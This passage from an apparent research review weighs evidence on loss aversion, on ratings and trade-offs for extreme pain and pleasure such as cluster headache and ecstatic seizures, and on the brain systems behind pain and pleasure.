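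Small changes in wording can have large effects. *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* (Ert and Erev, 2013) compares two versions of a bet with an even chance of winning 2,000 dollars or losing 500. Only 45 percent of people said yes when asked whether they would play it, but 78 percent took it when the alternative was a certain 0 dollars. If value is linear in money, anyone who refuses this bet must have a lambda above 4, so the wording changed the share of participants with an implied lambda above 4 by 33 percentage points. One reason may be that refusing a bet feels like leaving things as they are, while taking a certain zero feels like an active choice.

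Lambda also depends on the other gains and losses on offer. Walasek and Stewart, in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* (2015), tested a theory called decision by sampling, in which people judge a gain by ranking it against other gains they remember, and a loss by ranking it against other losses. Suppose an experiment offers gains of 10, 20, 30 and 40 dollars and losses of 5, 10, 15 and 20. A gain of 20 is the second smallest gain, and a loss of 10 is the second smallest loss. If only rank matters, people weigh the two equally, and lambda seems to be 2. If the ranges are swapped, it seems to be 0.5. In four experiments, Walasek and Stewart found loss aversion when the range of gains was wider, the reverse when the range of losses was wider, and little of either when the ranges matched. Rakow, Cheung and Restelli, in *Losing my loss aversion* (2020), found a median lambda of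 1.54 among people who saw high gains and low losses, and 0.94 among people who saw low gains and high losses.

André and de Langhe argue in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal in Walasek and Stewart* that these results don't show loss aversion vanishing. They object that the lambdas aren't comparable because each group faced different bets, and that the groups don't differ when lambda is estimated only from the bets that every group saw. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021), in *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains*, concede this but reply that the groups accepted those shared bets at very different rates, which prospect theory can't explain. They conclude that lambda isn't a reliable measure of loss aversion, which undermines the estimate of 1.31 as well as the estimate of 2.25.

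If the value function's exponents for gains (alpha) and losses (beta) differ, the loss-aversion coefficient lambda depends on the unit of money. Suppose alpha is 0.8, beta is 0.9 and lambda is 2 when sums are in dollars. Switching to cents multiplies lambda by 100 to the power of alpha minus beta, about 0.63, so the same choices now give a lambda of 1.26. The problem disappears if the two exponents are equal, as Walasek, Mullett and Stewart assumed, but many papers in the Brown data allow them to differ.

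Selective publication seems to matter less. If journals prefer papers that confirm loss aversion, unpublished papers should have lower estimates, and Brown and colleagues found that they did, by about 0.27. That would put lambda near 1.7, and the difference might be due to chance. Many of the most precise estimates also lie close to 1. They think this is more likely a statistical artefact than a sign that the true value is about 1 and journals favoured less precise papers with higher estimates, because the pattern appears only among papers that reported a standard error, and editors have no reason to be biased only towards those.

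Most of the gap between 1.955 and 1.07 therefore probably comes from how experimenters build the bets. Brown and colleagues could explain only 14.4 percent of the variation by features of the studies, but their analysis left out the features Yechiam and Zeif selected on, which are whether gains and losses were equal and whether the questions came in order. A value near 1.07 is an average over different stakes, and lambda seems to rise with the stake, so it isn't a constant of human nature either.

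### Is loss aversion a general principle?

In *The loss of loss aversion* (2018), David Gal and Derek Rucker argued that the evidence does not support the claim that losses generally have more impact than gains. They accept that losses sometimes weigh more, but think gains sometimes do too, depending on the circumstances. Jason Collins, who quotes their abstract in his blog post *Kahneman and Tversky's "debatable" loss aversion assumption*, comes to a similar view in *The case against loss aversion* (2019). He finds the best evidence for loss aversion in risky bets with substantial stakes, and thinks that much of the rest has other explanations.

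The endowment effect is the main remaining example of loss aversion. In classic experiments, people who have just received a mug ask more to sell it than others will pay to buy one, and the usual explanation is that giving up the mug is a loss. According to *Case Re-Opened* (Social Science Space, 2021), Gal came to suspect that most people didn't care much about the mug, and that both owners and buyers stuck with what they had out of inertia. Zeif and Yechiam's results are consistent with this. They had 400 people price a lottery ticket as both sellers and buyers, and selling prices were 1.73 times buying prices. Yet the same people showed no loss aversion in small bets (average lambda 0.91), and the two measures were only weakly correlated (0.17). Mrkva and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.55, but they used rising lists for both tasks, so people who treat any list as a test would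 have scored high on both.

Yechiam (2018) traced the evidence behind Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper and concluded that they and others had read too much into it. He notes that they asserted loss aversion in that paper without reporting an experiment that tested it. Kahneman and Tversky's other results have held up better. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put the original questions to people in 19 countries and reproduced most of the patterns. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that loss aversion causes the choices. Many of the original problems involve only gains or only losses, and lambda, the loss-aversion coefficient, plays no part in those.

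Defenders of loss aversion also have a reasonable case. In *Loss Aversion Has Moderators, But Reports of its Death are Greatly Exaggerated*, Mrkva and colleagues accept that the effect varies with age, knowledge and other factors. Even the critics find that most people are reluctant to take a coin toss for 100 dollars. The two sides disagree about how small the stakes can be before the effect disappears, and about whether to call it loss aversion if it appears only when the stakes are large.

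### When a loss costs more than it hurts

Large losses can have consequences that small ones don't. Suppose a woman has 300 dollars in the bank and owes 250 in rent tomorrow. Winning 100 dollars on a coin toss would buy her a good dinner, but losing 100 would leave her unable to pay the rent. She would be foolish to accept the bet, however she felt about the money itself. Yechiam suggests that such consequences, including ruin, explain some of the reluctance to risk large sums. They would also explain why lambda is close to 1 for stakes of 6 dollars and higher for stakes of 100.

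*Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) models this idea mathematically. An agent with a stock of some resource repeatedly chooses between a safe option and a risky one, and the game ends in catastrophe if the stock falls too low. The agent picks whatever gives the highest expected payoff over time, with no special dislike of losses. Its choices look loss averse because a step down reduces its future payoff more than an equal step up increases it. The effect is greatest when the stock is just above the catastrophic level, but it persists as the stock grows. Lambda settles above 1, even if wins and losses are the same size.

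Impatience makes the model agent more loss averse. Near the line, a catastrophe is only a step or two away, but the benefit of winning is spread over many later rounds, which an impatient agent discounts heavily.

The same logic applies to animals that live close to starvation. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, observe that such animals should weigh losses more heavily than gains even if suffering and enjoyment take the same resources to produce. So we should expect a lambda above 1 in a hungry animal, or in a woman with rent to pay, whether or not their worst feelings are stronger than their best.

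Feelings may still be part of the mechanism. Brown and colleagues mention a study by De Martino and colleagues (2010) of two people with damage to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, who showed no loss aversion. Two patients are weak evidence, but if the finding holds up, it suggests that emotion at the moment of choice pushes people away from losses. It doesn't show that a loss, once it happens, feels worse than the gain would have felt good.

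### Expected and actual feelings

A lambda estimated from choices measures how much an outcome counts in a decision, which can differ from how it feels afterwards. In *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (2006), Kermer, Driver-Linn, Wilson and Gilbert found that people expected losing money in a gambling task to affect their feelings more than winning the same amount. When they gambled, the losses affected them less than they had predicted. Kermer and colleagues attribute the error to people underestimating how readily they will explain a loss away and overestimating how long they will dwell on it.

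If Kermer and colleagues are right, someone can turn down a fair bet because she expects a loss to hurt more than it would, so her loss-aversion coefficient, lambda, reflects a mistaken forecast. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues found that people make the same kind of error about bad events in general. However, laboratory losses are small and easy to explain away, which may be harder to do after losing one's savings.

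The size of a sum of money affects how people rate gaining or losing it, just as it affects how they bet. Harinck, Van Dijk, Van Beest and Mersmann (2007) asked people how pleasant or unpleasant it would be to gain or lose various sums. People rated losses as more unpleasant than the matching gains were pleasant only for sums above 50 euros.

Ratings may also hide a real difference between gains and losses. McGraw, Larsen, Kahneman and Schkade (2010), in *Comparing Gains and Losses*, noted that studies of people's feelings about gains and losses often found no asymmetry, although most of their own participants refused an even chance of winning or losing 50 dollars. They suspected that people rate a loss of 50 dollars against other losses and a gain of 50 dollars against other gains, much as they call one cat enormous and one horse tiny without believing that the cat is larger. A rating of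 −3 for the loss and +3 for the gain might then stand for feelings of different strength. In their studies, the loss had more effect than the gain when people compared the two directly, but the difference tended to disappear when people rated each on a scale from negative to positive.

This gives some experimental support to Mathison's worry about unequal steps on rating scales. It weakens the results of Kermer and colleagues less, because they compared the forecast of a loss with the experience of one, and a scale should affect both ratings in the same way. Direct comparison can be biased too. Someone who weighs a loss against a gain in her head is experiencing neither, and the belief that losses hurt more may shape her answer, just as it shapes forecasts.

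The evidence that losses feel worse than equal gains feel good is weaker than the evidence that people avoid losses. When a difference in feeling appears, it is modest, and it appears for larger sums or when people compare losses and gains directly.

### From money to torture

Most of the evidence on lambda concerns money. Of the 185 studies in the Brown data, 154 used monetary rewards and two concerned health. In a separate experiment on risky health outcomes, *Ambiguity preferences for health*, the median participant treated a gain as equal in effect to a loss when the gain was between 1.45 and 1.92 times as large. That ratio is somewhat lower than researchers usually find for money, so bringing the stakes closer to bodily suffering did not raise lambda. But the participants only imagined the health outcomes, because researchers can't make people ill at random.

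The reference point is a further obstacle because it can change. If a worker expects a bonus of $1,000 and gets $600, she has gained $600 compared with yesterday and lost $400 compared with what she expected. In the Brown data, three-quarters of the estimates used zero as the reference point, and others used what people already had or what they expected. Evolutionary arguments about the value of success and failure also have to choose a baseline.

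Gains and losses are measured from a reference point, which can differ from the hedonic zero. A patient whose pain drops from −8 to −4 after an injection has made a gain but is still in severe pain. A guest who leaves a wonderful party for a pleasant one has suffered a loss without feeling bad at any moment. Lambda is the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain, while the intensity asymmetry compares how far the worst and best states are from zero. Suppose a man in a warm bath at +2 gets out into a room where he feels 0, then gets back in. With a lambda of 2, getting out weighs twice as much as getting back in, even though both are two-point changes between the same states.

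The value function is a power function with no upper or lower limit, so it doesn't identify a best or worst outcome. Calculating the ratio between the extremes requires a guess about the largest gain and the largest loss a person can feel. Tversky and Kahneman estimated a lambda of 2.25 and exponents of 0.88. With those numbers, a loss has 2.25 times the weight of a gain of the same size. If the largest gain is three times the size of the largest loss, its value is 3^0.88, or about 2.6, times that of a gain the size of that loss, so it outweighs the loss.

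Lambda rises with the stakes, from about 1 at 20 dollars to 1.5 at 100. This doesn't establish that it is very large when the stake is torture, because the danger of ruin could produce the rise without any change in feeling, and nobody has measured whether the rise continues at higher stakes. In prospect theory, a person who would refuse an hour of torture for any prize has an unlimited lambda for that hour, but it would be strange to infer that the hour is infinitely far from neutral.

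## Ratings and trade-offs at the extremes of pain and pleasure

Few people have been in the worst states a human can be in, and researchers have hardly ever asked anyone to compare those states with the best ones. The direct evidence on these extremes consists of some pain surveys, a small survey of both pain and pleasure, a few patients' accounts, and several studies of the trade-offs people say they would accept.

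### The worst pains

Cluster headache is useful for studying extreme pain because the attacks recur, so people who have it know the pain well. According to *Non‐Invasive Vagus Nerve Stimulation in Cluster Headache*, a clinical guideline, the pain is around one eye, lasts 15 minutes to three hours, and can return up to eight times a day.

Burish and colleagues (2021), in *Cluster headache is one of the most intensely painful human conditions*, surveyed 1,604 people with the condition online. They asked them to rate an attack from 0 to 10, and to rate any other pains on a list that they had also had. Cluster headache averaged 9.7, and 72.1 percent of respondents gave it a 10. Ingraham, in *What are the worst kinds of chronic pain?*, reproduces the averages for all 17 conditions, including these:

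| Condition | People who rated it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster headache attack | 1,604 | 9.7 |
| Labour | 308 | 7.2 |
| Pancreatitis | 30 | 7.0 |
| Kidney stones | 239 | 6.9 |
| Gallstones | 111 | 6.3 |
| Gunshot wound | 25 | 6.0 |
| Migraine attack | 663 | 5.4 |
| Broken bone | 868 | 5.2 |
| Heart attack | 34 | 5.0 |
| Stab wound | 87 | 4.9 |

Everyone in the table had cluster headache, so the 25 people who rated a gunshot wound were comparing it with their own attacks. This is better than comparing ratings from separate groups of gunshot victims and headache patients, who might use the scale differently. But the ratings are probably biased towards making cluster headache look worse. Someone may be comparing an attack from that morning with a kidney stone from fifteen years ago. People who fill in a long questionnaire about cluster headache may also have worse cases than other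 patients, or want others to take the illness seriously.

The ratings seem to track more than word choice. The 1,157 people who gave their attacks a 10 were more likely than the rest to report a red or watering eye (91 percent compared with 85) and a sweating face (60 percent compared with 49). They also had more attacks, about 4.0 a day compared with 3.5. These differences are fairly small, and respondents reported their own symptoms.

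The clinical guideline reports that cluster headache leads 55 percent of patients to consider suicide. Someone who would rather die than have another attack would give up every future pleasure to avoid it. However, the figure reflects the whole illness, including dread of the next attack, and people also consider suicide over things that hurt much less at any one moment.

### The most intense pleasures

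There seems to be no survey of intense pleasure on this scale. The closest is a 2019 survey by the Qualia Research Institute, a San Francisco group that studies consciousness, which Gómez-Emilsson and Percy used in their paper on heavy-tailed valence. The institute paid 110 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, $1.75 each to describe their three best and three worst experiences. It discarded 13 responses that looked like they came from bots or were not serious, leaving 97 people with an average age of 36.5 and nearly equal numbers of men and women.

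The paper describes these respondents as highly educated people with a master's qualification. But in *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, Gómez-Emilsson (2019) explains that "Masters" is a label for Mechanical Turk workers with a good record of approved tasks, and that he required it for only 90 of the 110 responses. So the sample is better understood as reliable online workers than as graduates.

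The respondents' best experiences were mostly events in family life. They listed falling in love (42 times), the birth of a child (41), marriage (21), sex (19) and orgasm (11). On a scale from 0 to 10, the birth of a child averaged 9.19 and orgasm 8.24. The most common bad experiences were the death of a father (19), childbirth (16), the death of a grandmother (13) and the death of a mother (11). A mother's death averaged 9.4, childbirth 7.94 and kidney stones only 5.97. Childbirth is on both lists, and some mothers may have had their best and worst experiences within minutes of each other. People asked about their worst experiences often think of grief, which is not on the list of medical conditions.

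Gómez-Emilsson admits that the survey lacked rigour. Respondents were not told whether "experience" meant a minute or a month, or whether the pain should be physical or emotional, so one could compare an orgasm with a wedding and another a broken arm with a year of divorce.

The questionnaire also asked people whether their worst pain or their best pleasure was more intense. The intensity asymmetry concerns this same comparison, but even a clear answer from 97 online workers would be weak evidence about the extremes. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy write that a larger sample would let researchers investigate asymmetries between pleasure and pain.

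In Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's main result, the median respondent rated their most extreme pain as twice as intense as their second most extreme, and gave the same ratio for pleasure. Because six or seven doublings make a factor of about 100, they argue that only a few such steps separate the mildest experiences from ones a hundred times as intense. They also simulated people who remember 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences. The survey answers fitted a lognormal distribution of intensities, in which a few values are far larger than the rest, better than a bell curve. People who say "twice as good" as a figure of speech could produce the same pattern, and they acknowledge that exaggeration is a concern.

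Even if the answers are accurate, they can't show whether pain or pleasure reaches the greater intensity. A woman whose two worst pains were at −100 and −50, and whose two best pleasures were at +10 and +5, would answer "twice" to both questions. So would a woman whose two worst pains were at −10 and −5, and whose two best pleasures were at +100 and +50.

Stronger claims about pleasure come from people with unusual brains or on unusual drugs. Some people with epilepsy have ecstatic seizures. Gómez-Emilsson quotes a 64-year-old patient who felt an immense joy "above physical sensations", and a letter in which Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy, described a happiness unimaginable in a normal state. In *The Idiot*, his character Prince Myshkin says a few seconds of such bliss are worth ten years of life. Taken literally, if the bliss lasts five seconds, each second is worth about 63 million seconds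 of ordinary life.

The prince's trade is between bliss and ordinary life, so it doesn't show how much pain the bliss would make up for. He is also a fictional character, though Dostoevsky probably drew on his own seizures. And a seizure might produce a conviction that something is immensely valuable without producing equally immense pleasure. Similarly, people who had taken a strong dose of the psychedelic drug 5-MeO-DMT usually told Gómez-Emilsson that the experience was at least 100 times as intense as everyday experience, but they were describing how much consciousness there seemed to be, not how good it felt.

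Four of the 97 respondents named MDMA among their three best experiences. Gómez-Emilsson cites surveys in which about 12 percent of people have used the drug. If the respondents were typical, perhaps 12 of them had tried it, and a third of those ranked it alongside love and the birth of their children. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that many people could have more intense pleasures than the ones they have had.

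### What a 10 means

People decide for themselves what the top of a rating scale means. WISH-TV's *Migraine pain worse than childbirth for some, survey reveals* reports a poll, paid for by the drug company Eli Lilly, in which 518 people with migraine rated their most severe headache an average of 8.6 on a scale of one to ten. People with cluster headache rated a migraine attack 5.4. One question asked about the worst headache ever and the other about an attack, but it would be natural for people who have known something worse to rate a migraine lower.

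Suppose a migraine has a true intensity of 50, in a unit nobody can observe. A woman who can't imagine any pain beyond 60 would rate it about 8.3 out of 10. Her brother, who has had cluster headaches with an intensity of 95 and sets his 10 there, would rate the same migraine about 5.3, though neither of them is exaggerating.

One point can also cover a different range of intensity on the pain scale than on the pleasure scale, as Mathison suspects. So the similar average ratings for a mother's death (9.4) and a child's birth (9.19) don't show that the two experiences are equally far from neutral.

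The top of the scale may also compress experiences that differ greatly in intensity. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy tested this by comparing two answers from the same person. If someone rates her two worst pains 10 and 8, the ratio of her scores is 1.25. When asked directly how many times worse the worst pain was, 86 percent of respondents gave a larger ratio than that of their scores, and 88 percent did so for pleasure. They suggest that people use the scale fairly evenly up to 8 or 9 and then fit everything more extreme into the last point or so.

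Some people who design pain scales also say that pain rises faster than the numbers on their scales. The entomologist Justin Schmidt, who rated insect stings from 1 to 4, said that each step meant roughly ten times the pain, so a 4 would be about 1,000 times as painful as a 1. The makers of the KIP scale for cluster headache say that a 10 is ten times as intense as a 5. If every step on the KIP scale multiplies the pain by the same factor, that factor is about 1.6, and a 10 is about 63 times as intense as a 1. Both claims are based on experienced people's impressions rather than measurements, and they differ on how fast pain grows.

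A labelled magnitude scale partly solves this problem. Barry Green and colleagues developed one in 1993 by asking people how strong they took words such as "weak" and "strong" to be, then placing the words on a line accordingly. On a line from 0 to 100, "weak" is at about 6, "moderate" at 17, "strong" at 35 and "very strong" at 53. Nearly half of the line is above "very strong", which leaves room to distinguish experiences that a 0 to 10 scale squeezes together.

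In the general version, the top of the line is the strongest imaginable sensation of any kind. Someone whose worst pain is a stubbed toe has to rate it against a thunderclap or a glimpse of the midday sun, so it doesn't go at the top just because they have felt no worse pain. This makes pain ratings easier to compare between people who have seen and heard much the same things. But it works best in the middle of the range. For someone with cluster headache, the strongest sensation of any kind may be the headache itself, and then the top of the line again depends on their experience of pain.

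Another possibility is to give everyone the same physical reference. In an online forum discussion of Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's paper, one commenter proposed having people put a hand on a desk and placing a jug with three gallons of water on top of the hand. The experimenter would call that pain 20 and ask people to rate other pains relative to it, with no upper limit. However, the jug would hurt some people more than others. Measuring pleasure in the same unit would also require people to say which pleasure is as good as the jug is bad.

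### States worse than death

Health economists regularly ask people to value states worse than death, which may help measure the worst suffering. They often use the time trade-off. If someone finds ten years with an illness as good as four years in full health, the illness gets a value of 0.4 on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0.

For states worse than death they need a different question. One version offers a choice between dying now and living *t* years in the bad state followed by 10 − *t* years in full health. If a person finds the two options equally good, the healthy years must exactly make up for the bad ones, so the value *v* of the bad state satisfies:

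*t* × *v* + (10 − *t*) = 0, and therefore *v* = −(10 − *t*)/*t*

A person who would accept at most five years in the state to get five healthy years afterward gives it a value of −1, while someone who would accept at most three months, even with nine years and nine months of health to follow, gives it −39. A few answers as low as −39 would dominate any average, so researchers have usually rescaled the negative values to keep them at or above −1.

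In a newer version of the time trade-off, ten healthy years come before ten years in the bad state, and respondents say how many years of full health, *x*, would be equally good. The value of the bad state is then (*x* − 10)/10. Since *x* can't be less than 0, the value can't be less than −1. Someone who would rather die immediately than live those twenty years can't express how much worse than death they consider them.

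Both versions therefore put the worst possible state no further below death than full health is above it. The method creates this symmetry, so the published numbers can't show how the extremes compare. Full health is also a poor stand-in for the best pleasure, since healthy people spend most of their time near the middle of the range between the worst pain and the best pleasure. The values therefore compare years of illness with years of ordinary life. If anything, the raw answers show that some people would not accept even a short time in certain states in exchange for a long healthy life, which leaves open whether they would accept it in exchange for ecstasy.

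### How much happiness would make up for suffering

*Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* (Contestabile, 2022) describes a study in which Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2022) asked participants to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always had extremely positive experiences while the rest always had extremely negative ones. Participants then gave the percentage of happy people needed to make the world positive overall, meaning that it would be better for the world to exist than not.

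The average answer was about 76 percent, which in a world of 1,000 people means 760 happy people and 240 suffering ones, or about three to one. For mild happiness and mild suffering, the ratio was about 1.5 to one. The ratio rises with intensity, much as lambda rises with the size of a bet, which suggests that people see the asymmetry as largest at the extremes.

But a ratio of three to one does not mean that participants thought the suffering was three times as intense. Some may have given suffering extra moral weight, and others may dislike any world in which some people are always miserable while others are always happy. The average also doesn't show how much participants disagreed. If a third of them answered 100 because they thought no amount of happiness would be enough, and the rest answered 64, the average would still be 76.

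Contestabile argues that the ratio reflects experience rather than moral judgement. Caviola and colleagues asked a separate group about happiness and suffering within one life, and the answers were close to those about different people. Contestabile reasons that the two sets of answers should differ if participants were applying a moral rule about harm to others. However, people can also give extra weight to suffering in their own lives. Mathison's view that suffering is worse for a person than equally intense happiness is good for them would raise the ratio in both cases, even if the best and worst states were equally intense.

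According to Contestabile, a pilot study by the same researchers suggests that people may want a much larger majority of happy lives when they feel personally responsible for the outcome. The intensity of a stranger's agony can't depend on who is responsible for it, so at least some of the ratio must come from something other than intensity.

The participants also had to rely on imagination, since few of them can have had extremely positive or extremely negative experiences all the time. People tend to overestimate the effect of bad events more than that of good ones. The ratio is evidence that people judge extreme suffering harder to make up for than mild suffering, but weaker evidence about how these experiences feel.

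### Exchanging minutes of pain for minutes of pleasure

A more direct test would ask people how many minutes of their best pleasure would make up for one minute of their worst pain. Researchers do not seem to have run this test. Tomasik's remark that most people would not accept torture in exchange for any equally long happy event is plausible, but it is his impression, not a survey result.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose something similar for pleasure alone. They would ask how many reasonably pleasant days (5 to 7 out of 10) a person would turn into bland ones (2 or 3) in exchange for one more day at 9 or 10. Researchers could ask matching questions about pain. To compare pleasure with pain, they would also need to ask about at least one trade between the two.

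Suppose a woman would accept an hour of toothache for an hour at a concert, but not for anything less enjoyable. The toothache is then as far below zero as the concert is above it. If an hour of her worst pain is as bad for her as 200 hours of toothache, and an hour of her best pleasure is as good as 50 hours of concerts, then her worst pain is four times as far from zero as her best pleasure. Each comparison involves states she has known and can think about fairly calmly, so it is easier to make than a direct comparison of torture and ecstasy.

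The calculation assumes that 50 hours count 50 times as much as one hour. In the forum discussion of Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's paper, a commenter warned that people probably don't weigh duration this way when they make decisions, even if the suffering itself adds up evenly. The fiftieth hour of concerts may also be boring. If so, it would take more than 50 hours to match her best pleasure, and the calculation would make that pleasure look more intense than it is. Spreading shorter stretches over many months might reduce the problem.

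### Memory and choices in the moment

Nearly all ratings of extreme experiences come from memory. People remember an episode largely by its most intense moment and its end, which psychologists call the peak-end rule. In a 1993 experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, 32 volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly but stayed unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 chose the longer one, even though it added more pain to the same first 60 seconds.

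People tend to remember the peak of an experience, which helps research on peaks. But the ending also influences their ratings, and this is more of a problem because extreme experiences end so differently. Labour usually ends with a baby, and a mother who remembers holding her child may rate the hours before it as less painful. People with cluster headaches know when one ends that another is coming. This difference might explain some of the gap between the ratings of 7.2 for labour and 9.7 for cluster headaches.

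People who are not in pain also find it hard to recall how it felt, and bad memories tend to fade faster than good ones. Both would make past agony seem milder than it was, so surveys might underestimate the asymmetry. Gómez-Emilsson therefore suggests restricting future surveys to very recent experiences. Comparing people who have just had an attack with people who had one months ago would help measure this effect of memory.

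Asking people during the experience avoids these errors, but people in agony or bliss may accept almost any terms. Tomasik mentions religious people who have sex before marriage despite believing that they may suffer forever for it. This could mean that the pleasure is enormous, but he adds that they may continue because stopping would be painful. Strong drug cravings are similar because they are themselves unpleasant. The choice to continue then depends on both how good the experience is and how badly the person wants to avoid stopping.

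In an exchange that Tomasik quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that we should value experiences on the scale of the person who has them, not by an outsider's tastes. That is reasonable, but a person's own answer changes with her state, and Tomasik sides with the answer she gives during torture. Choosing that answer is a moral decision, and it doesn't show how intense her pain is compared with someone else's bliss.

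### Few people have known both extremes

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, distinguishes the range of experience a person actually has from the range a person could have. Its examples of the possible extremes are being tortured as a prisoner of war and scoring the winning point in a championship, and most people will never experience either. A survey of the general public measures the ranges people have actually had.

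Cluster headache affects roughly one person in a thousand, so a survey of 97 people will most likely include nobody who has it. If an equally rare pleasure were unrelated to cluster headache, only about one person in a million would have experienced both. The headache survey covered 1,604 people who knew the pain well, but it did not have them rate their best pleasure on the same scale.

Rethink Priorities quotes a review which found that the same mild stimulus can cause intense pain in one person and almost none in another. People who feel pain strongly may or may not feel pleasure strongly, so comparing one group's worst pain with another group's best pleasure can't replace asking the same people about both.

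### How long the extremes last

Severe pain can last much longer than the most intense pleasure. Ingraham's list of the worst chronic pains includes complex regional pain syndrome, advanced cancer and nerve damage, all of which can hurt for months with little relief. Cluster headache comes in bouts that last from a week to a year. A patient who has four one-hour attacks a day for eight weeks spends 224 hours in pain. An orgasm or an ecstatic seizure usually lasts less than a minute, and 20 seconds of such pleasure every day for eight weeks adds up to about 19 minutes.

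Other pleasures last longer. The effects of MDMA last several hours, though they weaken with frequent use, and people may be in love for months. But someone in love spends much of the day thinking about other things. A person with severe nerve pain can be distracted too, though probably less often.

Duration affects how much suffering a life contains, and it can also distort ratings of intensity. Someone who says that a year of back pain was worse than a broken leg may mean that the total pain was greater, not that it was more intense. In their cluster headache survey, Burish and colleagues found no link between how long a person's attacks lasted and how intense the person rated them. This suggests that people can separate duration from intensity when rating a single, familiar kind of attack. They are less likely to manage this when comparing very different experiences, such as a marriage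 and an orgasm.

How much a pain matters to someone depends on more than its intensity and duration. Ingraham knew a man with two equally intense chronic pains, one in his foot and one in his shoulder. The man complained for months about the foot pain, which stopped him from going for walks, but never mentioned the shoulder.

### What the evidence supports about humans

Of ratings, trade-offs and counts of noticeable steps, only trade-offs have so far provided evidence about the extremes. People have rated severe pains and great joys, but on separate scales. Nobody has counted the noticeable steps from neutral to the worst pain or the best pleasure. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy describe such a count, but only as a thought experiment, since nobody could carry it out.

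People's trade-offs are some evidence for the intensity asymmetry. When people imagine extreme lives, they want about three happy ones for each miserable one, and some patients would rather die than go on living with a pain. Fear and moral conviction explain part of this, but probably not all of it, because people much more readily describe a pain that made everything else irrelevant than a pleasure that did. It is therefore likely, though far from certain, that the worst pains people actually experience are more intense than the best pleasures they experience.

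This is less certain for the worst and best experiences a human brain could have. Ecstatic seizures suggest that the brain can produce pleasures well beyond those of ordinary life, but too few people have them, and their accounts are too literary, to show how these pleasures compare with the pain of cluster headaches. Gómez-Emilsson hopes to extend his survey to people who have had cluster headaches and people who have taken 5-MeO-DMT. It would be even more useful to study people who have had both, particularly soon after each experience.

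The size of the asymmetry is the least certain of all. If experiences rated at the top of a 0 to 10 scale can differ in intensity by ten times or more, that may be true of pain, pleasure or both. The ratings and trade-offs people have given so far are consistent with the worst pain being anywhere from twice to a hundred times as far from neutral as the best pleasure.

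## How the brain produces pain and pleasure

If the brain's system for pain were more powerful than its system for pleasure, anatomy could answer some of the questions that ratings and trade-offs leave open. Neuroscientists have found several differences between the two systems, but most concern how easily pain or pleasure starts, how long it lasts or how strongly it drives behaviour, and few concern how bad or good it can feel.

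### Pain pathways

Pain from an injury usually begins in nociceptors, nerve cells whose endings respond to damage, or to heat, pressure and chemicals strong enough to cause it. Nociceptors send signals to the spinal cord and from there to the brain. They depend partly on Nav1.7, a channel that lets sodium into the cell, to send these signals. According to *CRISPR*, a 2025 review of gene editing in anaesthesia, turning down the gene for this channel in the sensory nerves of mice reduced pain in three tests without affecting movement.

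Pleasure has fewer dedicated nerve endings than pain, though the tongue has receptors for sweetness, and some slow fibres in hairy skin respond best to gentle stroking. Nociceptors, the nerve endings that detect damage, help an animal notice injury quickly, but they don't determine how bad the resulting feeling can get, just as the sensor in a smoke alarm doesn't determine how loud the siren is. Grief, which many people list among their worst experiences, doesn't need nociceptors.

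The pain system also becomes more sensitive after an injury. Sunburnt skin hurts under a warm shower because inflammation makes nociceptors, and the spinal cells they connect to, respond to weaker stimuli. This sensitisation can last as long as its cause. In endometriosis, tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Pain in Endometriosis*, a review, links persistent inflammation in the disease to increased sensitivity.

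A simple formula separates sensitivity from peak intensity. Suppose a stimulus of strength *x* produces a feeling of strength

*R* = *M* × *x* / (*x* + *K*)

where *M* is the strongest feeling the system can produce and *K* is the stimulus that produces half of it. If *M* is 10 and *K* is 9, a stimulus of 1 produces a pain of 1. If inflammation lowers *K* to 1, the same stimulus produces a pain of 5, but no stimulus can produce more than 10. Sore skin shows that *K* has fallen. It doesn't show whether *M* has risen.

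At least two pathways in the brain process pain signals. Shriver's *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare* describes a sensory pathway, which registers where a pain is, how strong it is, and whether it burns or cuts, and an affective pathway, which makes it unpleasant. Morphine seems to act more on the affective pathway, and patients who take it often say they still feel the pain but mind it less. Some patients with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain's frontal lobes, say the same. People with pain asymbolia, which can follow damage to the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, report pain but don't recoil from it.

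Pain ratings can therefore mislead. A patient on morphine might give a 7 for the strength of the sensation while feeling hardly any displeasure.

Animal experiments support the separation. Johansen and Fields, whose work Shriver describes, injected a chemical that excites neurons into the anterior cingulate of rats, and the rats then avoided the place where they had received the injection, although nothing had hurt them. Rats given an injection that quietened the same area did not avoid a place where they had received a painful stimulus.

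### Hedonic hotspots

Research on pleasure has relied heavily on the faces rats make. An experimenter runs sugar water into a rat's mouth through a tube and counts signs of enjoyment, such as rhythmic tongue movements and paw licking, and signs of disgust, such as gaping and head shaking. Human babies and other primates make many of the same faces. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues call the first set "liking" reactions, with quotation marks because they may occur without conscious pleasure.

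Berridge's group injected tiny amounts of drugs into different parts of the brain and found places where this increased "liking" for the same sugar water. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, puts each of these hedonic hotspots at about a cubic millimetre in a rat, and extrapolates from brain size to about a cubic centimetre in a person. They lie inside larger structures, including the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum deep in the front half of the brain, the orbitofrontal cortex above the eyes, the insula and the brainstem.

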